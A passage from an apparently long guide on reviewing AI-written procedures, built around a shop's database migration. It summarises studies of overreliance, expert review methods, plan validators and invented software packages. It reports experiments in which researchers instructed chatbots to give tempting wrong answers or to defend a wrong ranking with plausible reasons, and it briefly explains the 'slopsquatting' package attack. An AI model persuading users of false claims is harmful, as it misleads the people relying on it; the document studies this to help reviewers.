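The other feature let people pick a line, and the model rewrote the plan from there. The same model had written the original, so the new version could be just as wrong. Average trust was higher with this feature (4.45 out of 7, against 3.85 without it), but the share of correct judgements was lower (69% against 76%). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are only tentative evidence that refinement raises trust without improving judgement. The researchers suspect that people assume a revised plan is better. In the shop's case, a model could rewrite everything from step 7 onwards and the procedure would still lose the same orders.

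### Wrong answers to questions

Experiments with many more participants have measured how often people follow wrong answers to questions. They are only indirect evidence about plans, because an answer has no steps to carry out.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

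People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If following an answer counts as accepting it, the false acceptance rate was about 80% and the false rejection rate about 7%.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer on their own. People who worked alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% when it was set to give wrong answers and 71.0% when it was set to give right ones. These percentages include puzzles on which they ignored the chatbot. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is still a serious drop. People also chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so mostly when they were unsure. Access to it raised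 their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Reviewers who can't judge a procedure can also say so and pass it on. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a similar choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and people could always decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

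In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money depended on the answers, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100. The group with the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right.

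In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether people wanted it or not. People declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the AI. This experiment is the most relevant to reviewers, who always have the model's text in front of them.

### From test rates to ordinary use

None of these rates measures how often people go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers selected or created the incorrect items. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right. Their questions would also make a poor sample of AI errors in general. When they tried three newer models, all three failed on a question about a character's car but often answered the other questions correctly.

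As in the earlier example of 100 procedures, the share of accepted procedures that are faulty also depends on how many were faulty before review. But a reviewer who accepts 80% of faulty procedures and 90% of sound ones lowers the faulty share only slightly, whatever it was at the start. It falls from 5% to 4.5%, for example, or from 50% to 47%.

A high false acceptance rate means that the review removes few of the faults, not that most procedures in use are faulty.

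There is also no typical false acceptance rate to put into this calculation. Only 11% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants agreed with the bad advice about heartburn, experienced readers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after training, and up to 89% of people trusted the currency plan. Much of the difference probably depends on whether readers know enough to see the particular fault. Someone who wants a rate for their own reviewers would have to measure it on the kind of procedure those reviewers check.

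### Whether expertise, incentives or warnings help

In He and colleagues' study, experience with AI did not help people judge plans. People who reported more experience with language models trusted the agent more, but the correlation between their experience and how well they judged plans was only 0.05. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging the results. Participants rated their own experience with the tools, so these findings don't show how a banker would have judged the currency plan.

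Knowledge of the subject probably helps more, but it does not fully protect people. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts may struggle to see where an AI system is likely to do badly. Reasoning ability does not protect people consistently either. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, but in their second experiment the scores made no clear difference.

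The second experiment also gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit (72% compared with 75%). A lack of time is therefore not the main reason people follow wrong advice, at least on short puzzles. Long procedures could be different, since they take much longer than 30 seconds to check.

People rejected wrong advice more often when they had both rewards and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% among people who had neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, though they still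 followed wrong advice more than half the time.

That experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback, but Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With a reminder of these terms at every question, people who could consult the AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Without the AI, people under the same terms declined 41%. Small payments alone therefore seem to have little effect, though larger ones might have more.

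Feedback on procedures is hard to provide, because a reviewer learns whether a procedure worked only after someone has carried it out, and sometimes not even then. The shop's owner could approve the twelve steps, see every page load and conclude that the review had gone well, and might learn of a problem only when a customer asks about a missing parcel.

General warnings have worked least well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a separate experiment on 400 people, a permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But the measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some people became more confident after a poor decision.

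Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three fields. A warning that models often put steps in the wrong order would probably help a reviewer more than a general warning that models make mistakes, because it tells them what to look for.

Blanchard and colleagues also report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. The finding about sources seems to conflict with the evidence that people trust even irrelevant references. A likely explanation is that readers who open a source can spot errors more easily, while readers who don't open it trust the answer more because a source is cited.

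The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can doubt an answer and still not check it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the experiments measured only whether people relied on the answer in the end, so they can't show at which step a warning failed. The warning may have raised no doubt, or people may have had doubts but no practical way to settle them.

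Telling people that an AI wrote the text doesn't seem to help either. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) asked people to find inconsistencies in explanatory passages. They did about equally well whether the passage was attributed to a person, to an AI or to nobody. Reading comprehension and working memory predicted success better than the attribution did.

In a second experiment, Flores Cruz varied how fast the words appeared. People who saw 100 words a minute caught more inconsistencies than those who saw 600, but they were also more likely to report a problem in general, and they were no better at telling consistent text from inconsistent text. Asking reviewers to slow down might similarly reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. That can still be worthwhile where a faulty procedure does far more harm than a delay.

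### What overreliant people do

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The trip task, the closest to a procedure, had 20 planted errors, including wrong admission prices and places that aren't in Copenhagen, and people could look up the facts online. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final text.

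On the trip task, people with high overreliance often copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, usually taking whole paragraphs without editing them. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. On the article and trip tasks, some people scrolled through the task page with pauses near the start, apparently to read it carefully. This pattern never appeared in the groups of recordings with high overreliance. Several people with low overreliance also said they had formed a rough idea of the answer before they used the chatbot's.

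In the survival task, people who relied too much on the chatbot went back to it before each choice, while others read its answer once and finished the ranking on their own.

These patterns are correlations, and some follow almost automatically from how the score is calculated. A person who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any errors in it, which raises the score whatever the person was thinking. Pasting can also be a sensible way to save time when people have only 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation and unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to predict who will overrely. A manager therefore shouldn't use these patterns to grade reviewers. They are more useful as a reminder to read the task before the procedure. For example, an owner who first writes down that no order may go missing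 can then check the twelve steps against that requirement.

Most worryingly, some people doubted the chatbot and still relied on it too much. In the survival task, the chatbot ranked a box of matches third out of 15 items for survival on the moon, while the experts ranked it last. Nine overreliant people paused for a long time, then typed and revised further questions to the chatbot. One wrote, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who argued with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed it to keep to its ranking and defend it with plausible reasons.

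An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction and might have admitted the error. But a reviewer can't count on that, because a model that wrote a faulty step can also write a convincing defence of it. If the shop's owner wonders whether step 5 could lose orders, checking PostgreSQL's documentation is safer than asking the same model again.

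## Reviewing a procedure with experts

The shop's owner can look up a doubtful step in PostgreSQL's documentation, but first has to know which of the twelve steps to doubt. A database administrator is much more likely to know. However, an administrator who just reads the procedure and gives an opinion is open to the same influences as any other reader. A more careful review goes in this order:

1. Choose reviewers who have done the task.
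2. Before they see the procedure, ask them to write down its critical steps and limits.
3. Take the persuasive text out of the procedure.
4. Have them ask the same questions at every step.
5. Have them compare the procedure with a reference.
6. Record each reviewer's verdict before they talk to each other.

The evidence for these stages is uneven. Researchers have tested some of them, mostly on advice and answers, while others rest mainly on reasoning.

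### Choosing reviewers who have done the task

In *Testing ChatGPT ability to answer laypeople questions about cardiac arrest*, Scquizzato, Semeraro and colleagues (2024) asked 14 professionals and 16 laypeople to rate ChatGPT's answers to 40 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, the laypeople rated the answers higher than the professionals did, both for overall value (4.6 versus 4.0) and for comprehensiveness (4.5 versus 3.9).

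The difference in comprehensiveness matters more for procedures, because readers can notice a missing step only if they already know it belongs there. The laypeople were somewhat critical, since both groups gave their lowest scores to the answers about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which were the closest to procedures. However, the groups were small, and the raters knew whose answers they were judging.

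Researchers who compared chatbots' first-aid advice with official guidelines found many omissions of this kind. *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (Murk, Goralnick and colleagues, 2023) tested four voice assistants and ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2023. Of the 17 answers with CPR instructions, only 47% gave the depth of chest compressions and 35% gave the rate.

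Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, review other tests from that period. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave 60 answers about first aid for a heart attack, 20 for each of three countries. The review reports problems in 25% of the answers for the Gambia and the United States and in 45% of those for India. Its abstract describes the problems as omitted steps, but its results table describes them as inconsistent advice, so it is unclear what the figures count. In another test, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 nearly always recognised the emergency, but only 12 of 22 responses advised calling for help and 10 gave correct first aid.

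Newer models do better on the basics. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a 2026 test of six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated emergencies. According to Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, an account by one of the researchers, the models covered 90% of the essential points on average, such as where to press and how fast. They covered 70% of a longer list of everything that improves survival. That list included letting the chest rise fully between compressions, and an untrained reader is unlikely to notice if the instructions leave this out. As models improve, only a trained reviewer may notice the omissions that remain.

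A suitable reviewer for the shop has moved a PostgreSQL database while customers were using it. Twenty years of general computing experience is a poor substitute. So is experience of moving databases only at night with the shop closed, because step 5 would have caused no trouble then. The owner still has a part in the review, since the administrator may not know that orders arrive at all hours.

### Writing down the critical steps before reading

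"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they see or accept advice. In the simplest design, people make their own judgement first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this design on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel.

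One group chose an answer before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise it. A second group saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations agreed with the panel and half contained a deliberate error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation described the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

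| Recommendation | Measure | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Correct answers | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading | Copied the AI's plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Sound | Correct answers | 65.2% | 66.2% |

With misleading advice, the first group's odds of a correct answer were 1.91 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59), and its share of correct answers was about 16 percentage points higher. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an odds ratio of 1.91 doesn't mean 1.91 times as many correct answers.

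Judging first seems to have protected people from bad advice without making them more accurate than they would have been alone. When the advice was misleading, people who judged first did not differ significantly in accuracy from the group without AI, while people who saw the advice first did worse than that group. Yan treats this comparison as a rough benchmark because the group that judged first and the group without AI followed slightly different steps before their final answers.

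People who judge first may defend their answer against good advice. The experiment found no significant loss from this, but it was too small to rule one out. Those who judged first changed a wrong answer to a right one on 19.5% of the items when the advice was sound, and a right answer to a wrong one on 10.3% when it was misleading.

It is unknown whether experts would benefit from judging first as much as trainees would. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* (2026) argues that an experienced teacher can treat a machine-written lesson plan as a draft, whereas a novice may take the criteria for judging the plan from the plan itself. If so, experts have less to gain from judging first. But it takes them only a few minutes, and even an expert can forget a condition that the text doesn't mention.

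A reviewer doesn't need to write a whole procedure beforehand. It is enough to give them the task and the setting, and to ask for the intended result, the steps that must not go wrong and any limits. For the shop, an administrator might write:

- Every order in the old database must also be in the new one.
- Stop new orders before the copy begins, or transfer the late ones afterwards.
- Compare the orders in both databases before the shop reopens.
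- Keep the old database until someone has made that comparison.

An administrator with this list would probably notice the problem with steps 5 and 6 within a minute.

Limits are especially useful for quantities. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies* (2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and its smaller version with the American Heart Association's guidelines for children. One answer gave the dose of epinephrine in a cardiac arrest as 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, 100 times the guideline dose of 0.01 mg per kilogram. A reviewer might accept 1 mg as a plausible round number, but could hardly miss the error if they had written down 0.01 mg before reading the answer.

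The reviewer's list can also be wrong. In *Can ChatGPT-4o Handle the Heat?* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), burns consultants compared clinicians' and ChatGPT's advice on 20 burn scenarios with British guidelines. The clinicians' advice on pain relief was correct in only 65% of cases, and ChatGPT's in 30%. When a procedure differs from the list, the reviewer should therefore find out which is right before rejecting anything.

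### Taking out the persuasive text

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It therefore makes sense for someone other than the reviewer to remove the introduction, reassurances and arguments for each step before the review. Conditions, quantities, warnings, expected observations and stopping rules have to stay, because the user needs them to carry out the procedure.

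This stage has less direct support than the previous one, since the experiments on explanations used answers and puzzles rather than procedures. Removing explanations may also hide a useful clue. Suppose the model had added to step 5: "The copy is a consistent snapshot, so your data is safe." The first half is true and sounds reassuring, but an administrator who thought about the word "snapshot" would realise that the copy leaves out later orders.

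A reviewer can get the benefits of both the bare steps and the full text by reading the steps first. They can then form their own opinion of the procedure before reading the explanations, and treat each explanation as a claim to check.

### Asking three questions at each step

The main part of the review is to ask at each step what must already be true, what the step changes and how one would know that it had worked. Applied to the second half of the shop's procedure, the questions give these answers:

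| Step | What must already be true | What it changes | How one would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Copy the data | No orders are arriving, or something will transfer the late ones | The new database receives the orders that existed when the copy began | Compare the orders in both databases |
| 6. Start maintenance mode | This mode blocks every route by which orders arrive | New orders stop | Try to place an order |
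| 7. Read the log | The copy has finished | Nothing | The log shows copying errors, but not late orders |
| 8 and 9. Switch servers | The new database holds every order | The shop uses the new database | Check which server the shop connects to |
| 10. Open some pages | The shop is using the new server | Nothing | The pages show only that the shop can read some data |
| 11. Reopen the shop | The new database holds every order | New orders go only to the new database | Place a test order and find it there |
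| 12. Erase the old database | The new database holds everything worth keeping | The old orders are gone for good | Compare the databases before erasing |

At step 5, the reviewer checks steps 1 to 4 for anything that stops orders or transfers late ones, and finds nothing. A reviewer who misses this problem can still catch it at steps 8, 11 and 12, which all need a complete database.

The question about changes also shows that the owner can go back to the old server without losing orders only until step 11. After that step, each database contains orders that the other lacks. If the shop takes its order numbers from a counter in the database, two customers may even have the same order number. The comparison of orders should therefore come before step 11, not only before step 12, when the old database disappears.

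The reviewer should ask the questions again after any correction. Swapping steps 5 and 6, for example, makes the copy safe only if maintenance mode blocks every order. A customer might start paying just before the shop closes, and the payment company might confirm the order a minute later. Someone who has moved a live shop is likely to think of this.

Experts who check only whether each step is safe would miss many faults. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five emergencies. GPT-4o's overdose answers did not recommend naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, yet they got full marks for safety and lost marks only for accuracy and completeness. No step in them was dangerous, but a person who followed them could have left out the most important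 treatment.

The last question exposes vague steps. *From Intention to Implementation* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a biomedical study designed by GPT-4o, in which one step was to download publicly available datasets, but none were named. A researcher following that step couldn't tell whether they had completed it correctly.

Luo and colleagues also note that researchers don't have the patience to label errors in a protocol line by line. This is a fair objection to the method, since asking three questions about each of 50 steps requires 150 answers. A reviewer with little time can start with irreversible steps, such as step 12, and work backwards through whatever they depend on. In the shop's case, the reviewer would get from the erased database to the incomplete copy in two moves.

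### Comparing the procedure with a reference

A reference procedure is one that already has good support, such as a manufacturer's manual, a clinical guideline or a procedure the organisation has used successfully. Comparing the machine-written procedure with a reference is more useful after the step-by-step questions, because a reviewer who starts with the reference may check only whether the two texts look alike.

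Reviewers have to check a procedure against a reference that covers the same conditions. Some of the chatbot answers about children's emergencies told two rescuers to give 30 chest compressions and then 2 breaths. That ratio is correct for a rescuer working alone, but the guideline changes it to 15 and 2 when a second rescuer arrives. Similarly, the shop's procedure mixes parts of Google Cloud's two migration methods, so the reviewer has to compare the whole procedure with one method at a time.

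Reviewers also need more than a count of how many answers match a guideline. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared two chatbots' answers with a guideline on when patients should stop taking blood-thinning drugs before certain anaesthetic injections. Stopping too late can cause severe complications.

| Chatbot's advice | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the guideline | 64% | 62% |
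| Waiting time too short | 20% | 12% |
| Waiting time too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

The chatbots matched the guideline about equally often, but every wrong time ChatGPT gave was too short, while most of Gemini's were too long. A reviewer should therefore record what each difference would lead to if someone followed the procedure. In the shop, keeping the old database for ten days instead of seven uses a little more disk space, but copying before the closure loses orders.

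One expert's opinion is a weak standard for judging a procedure. Gendler and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT-4's recommendations for blood-pressure drugs conflicted with a cardiologist's for 38 of 40 patients. The study treated the cardiologist as correct, but without a second cardiologist or a guideline for comparison, we can't tell how often the cardiologist was right.

A perfect match can also mean little if someone wrote the procedure to fit the reference. After the 2026 test of CPR instructions, the researchers built their own system, ChatCPR, and repeatedly adjusted it to correct the failures they had seen. It then scored 100% on both checklists in the same simulations. This shows the corrections worked on those cases, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. If a model has revised a procedure until it satisfies a reviewer's checklist, the reviewer needs a check that the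 model hasn't seen.

### Recording verdicts separately and measuring agreement

Reviewers who discuss a procedure before deciding can all adopt the first speaker's opinion. The burns consultants in Lim and colleagues' study worked independently and didn't know whether a clinician or ChatGPT had written each answer. A third reviewer settled their disagreements. Anyone organizing a review can easily hide the author's identity and ask for written verdicts before any meeting.

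Reviewers should say whether they accept the procedure, and give the number of any faulty step and what would go wrong there. "I can't judge this step" has to be an acceptable answer. Reviewers can also say how sure they are, but their confidence is only a modest guide to whether they are right. In both AI groups, Yan's trainees were on average 77% confident when they were right and 63% to 65% confident when they were wrong.

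An overall score is a poor substitute for these details. The consultants gave the clinicians an average quality score of 4.33 out of 5 and ChatGPT 4.15, a difference that was not statistically significant. But ChatGPT's advice on pain relief was correct less than half as often as the clinicians'.

Studies of related tasks suggest that experts agree fairly well, but not completely:

| Source | What experts judged | Agreement |
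|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | 20 ChatGPT-4 answers about high blood pressure | 0.89 (Gwet's AC) |
| Egro and colleagues | 20 images of burns | 80%, or 0.77 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| Yan | 40 classroom scenarios, with AI advice for 20 of them | 0.60 to 0.75 (Kendall's W) |

The burns figures are from Egro, Henderson and Liu (2026), *Evaluating ChatGPT's Potential as a Burn Evaluation Tool in Acute Care Settings*, and cover three surgeons. Gwet's AC and Fleiss's kappa measure agreement beyond chance, while Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank a set of items. A value of 1 means complete agreement on all three, but lower values are not directly comparable. West and colleagues had a single researcher do the scoring and didn't measure agreement.

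High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. The reviewers of the blood-pressure answers found 17 of the 20 appropriate, so most of their agreement was probably about good answers. Someone who wants to catch faulty procedures needs to know whether reviewers agree on the bad ones. Experts may also agree because they share a wrong assumption. If two administrators both assume that the shop is closed during the copy, they will agree that step 5 is fine. A second reviewer therefore helps most by catching faults that the first one misses.

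When experts disagree about a procedure, checking the disputed claim is usually better than taking a majority vote. If four administrators approve the shop's procedure and a fifth writes that orders placed during step 5 will be lost, the documentation or a short test can show who is right. Similarly, Yan's study prioritized a scenario for revision when fewer than 80% of the experts agreed with the intended answer, or when they found another answer just as defensible.

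### How well expert scores predict results

Even experts who agree may be wrong about what will happen when someone carries out the steps. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this with research ideas instead of procedures. Experts had already scored the ideas, which were for getting better results from language models. Some came from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

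The study then gave 43 researchers one idea each at random, within topics they had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Finally, 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from, with four or five reviewers for each project. The average scores, from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
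|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the lead the AI ideas had on paper. The study doesn't establish that the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

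The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would succeed. For effectiveness, the correlation between the early and later scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. These figures are imprecise. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Different experts also gave the two sets of scores, and their ordinary disagreements would weaken any correlation. The later scores were still opinions, though they were based on real results.

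The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before anyone had carried out the ideas, reviewers often assumed they would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could see whether a method beat the alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high costs that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

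Researchers found some faults when they tried to follow the plans. One AI idea needed ethical dilemmas from a dataset that didn't exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the necessary information about speakers' social backgrounds. The researchers replaced or dropped such items, and changed about three details in each idea, whether a person or the AI had written it. In six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which may have weakened the results. But the AI ideas still lost significantly more when Si and colleagues left those six out.

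The weak correlations shouldn't be carried over to procedures. A research idea proposes something that nobody has tried, so even an excellent reviewer has to guess whether it will work. People have moved PostgreSQL databases many times, and the documentation explains what each command does, so an experienced administrator should be able to predict the result of a migration much better than a researcher can predict the result of an experiment. A procedure also has definite steps to inspect, which a research idea may lack. Si and colleagues dropped one project whose idea was so vague that the person assigned to it had to invent the method.

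The habit of assuming that things will work is more likely to carry over. An administrator may accept step 6 because maintenance mode normally stops orders, without knowing whether it does so in this shop. Reviewers can guard against this by marking each answer to the three questions as "checked" or "assumed". Before approving anything, they should check any assumptions that can be looked up, such as a command option or a dataset. Whoever carries out the procedure should test the remaining assumptions first.

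## Checking a procedure with software and AI models before running it

After an expert review, some steps still rest on assumptions, many of which software can check before anyone runs the procedure. A program applies the same rule to the fiftieth step as to the first, however confidently each is written. AI models can judge questions that no simple rule covers, but they also make mistakes, and people who consult them may start to make the same ones.

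### Turning prose into steps that a program can check

A program can check a procedure against fixed rules only if the procedure is in a form the program can read. For example, a structured version of the laboratory instruction "Incubate the plate at 37 °C for 30 minutes" lists the action (incubate), the object (the plate), the quantities with their units (37 °C and 30 minutes), what must already be true (the plate holds the samples) and what the step changes (the samples have incubated). The program can then check that every number has a unit, the equipment can reach every value, every named item exists, and earlier steps supply what each step needs.

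Range checks catch impossible values more reliably than values that are possible but wrong. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for turning written protocols into work for laboratory machines and people, lists the limits of 45 devices. One plate washer accepts 50 to 3,000 microlitres in steps of 50, so a program would reject 120 microlitres. One incubator accepts 4 to 50 °C. The researchers' examples of faults include a protocol with 4 °C in place of 37 °C. Both temperatures are within the incubator's range, so the check would miss the error. To catch it, someone would have to set a narrower range for that experiment.

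Converting a procedure into structured steps can also hide a fault, especially if a language model does the conversion. If the model fills in a missing temperature with a typical one, the structured version passes every check while the text that people will follow still has the gap. Li and colleagues' system leaves missing values blank during conversion. It also stores the original wording beside each structured step so a person can compare the two.

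### Tracking what is true after each step

A plan validator is a program that keeps a list of facts. Before each step, it checks whether the facts the step requires are on the list, and after the step it updates the list. This automates two of the questions from the expert review: what must already be true before a step, and what the step changes.

For the second half of the shop's procedure, two facts are enough: whether orders are arriving at the old database, and whether the new database holds every order. The validator also needs some rules. Copying makes the new database complete only if no orders are arriving. Maintenance mode stops orders. Nobody may switch the shop to the new server, reopen it or erase the old database unless the new database is complete. The validator would then work through the steps like this:

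| Step | Orders arriving afterwards | New database complete afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | |
| 5. Copy the data | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 6. Start maintenance mode | No | No | Allowed |
| 7. Read the log | No | No | Allowed |
| 8. Enter the new server's address | | | Stopped, because the new database is incomplete |

If the owner swaps steps 5 and 6, orders stop before the copy begins. The new database is then complete after step 5, and steps 8, 11 and 12 all pass.

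The validator found the fault only because someone had written the right rule about copying. With the simpler rule that copying makes the new database complete, it would have accepted the original twelve steps. A model that put the steps in the wrong order could easily write that simpler rule, so the rules should come from the documentation or from someone who has done the task. The rule about maintenance mode also doesn't cover late payment confirmations, so the validator could accept a procedure that still loses orders.

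Writing rules for a single migration would probably take longer than asking an administrator the three questions. The work makes more sense for an organisation that runs many similar procedures, because it can reuse the rules.

### Invented packages and existence checks

Whether named items exist is one of the easiest things to check automatically. Researchers have studied this check most closely for software packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues counted these invented names in 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that in this study, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named on average, and open-source models 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the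 overall rate for the same study as 19.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Newer counts depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of package names were invented across eight models. But several of these models were very small, and the highest rate, 63.1%, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing Rust. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), newer models invented 21 of 325 JavaScript package names, or about 6%. That figure counts each name once, however often it appears, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

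Even a low rate matters because of an attack called "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent, then waits for someone to install it. All five 2026 models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could use one of those names without knowing which of the five models a victim uses.

Once the attacker has registered the name, the package passes a simple existence check. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended. This rule would catch a package that an attacker registered after that date, but it would also flag honest new packages that a model had found through a web search. A late registration is therefore a reason to inspect the package more closely, but it doesn't prove that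 the package is harmful. Neither rule checks whether a real package does what the procedure needs.

An existence check can also reject valid names. Programming languages come with built-in modules that don't appear in the registries. When *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* made no allowance for these, the apparent rate of invented names rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* made two other mistakes. They relied on package lists from 2025, and they confused the name used in code with the name in the registry. In Python, for example, people install Pillow but refer to it in code as PIL. Anyone who builds such a check should try it on procedures known to work before trusting its rejections.

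An existence check for the shop would mean looking up each command and option in the documentation for its installed version of PostgreSQL. The twelve steps would pass, because every command and option in them exists.

### Rule checks in laboratory work

Laboratory protocols are harder to check than code because they mix exact quantities with instructions that only a trained person understands. In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn 100 published biology protocols into pseudocode, which is written like a computer program but only describes the steps. For each protocol, GPT-4 defined a set of named actions and rewrote the steps using only those actions. Software sent the result back for correction if it wasn't valid code, an action had no inputs or a number had no unit.

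A laboratory scientist then compared each result with the original, line by line. Of the 100 conversions, 59 needed no changes, 24 needed changes to no more than three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a missing unit, even though the software checked for missing units. Missing details and unexplained ingredients, such as the contents of a buffer solution, were more serious. Format checks can't find these errors, because code that leaves out a step is still valid.

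O'Donoghue and colleagues wanted to test models rather than approve protocols, so they also asked GPT-4 to choose the next action in a partly finished protocol. It chose correctly 70.6% of the time when the list of actions was in its original order, which tended to follow the protocol, and 57.0% when they shuffled the list. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison shows that a test can unintentionally reveal the order of the steps.

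LabCompiler tries to find and repair faults before it prepares a protocol for machines. A language model looks for suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. The system then compares the new version with the original to see whether the change solves the problem and leaves everything else intact. If not, the model tries again, up to 12 times, after which the system marks the protocol as unresolved. Some checks follow fixed rules, which the model can't override by reporting that its repair is fine. The system records the reason and evidence for every change.

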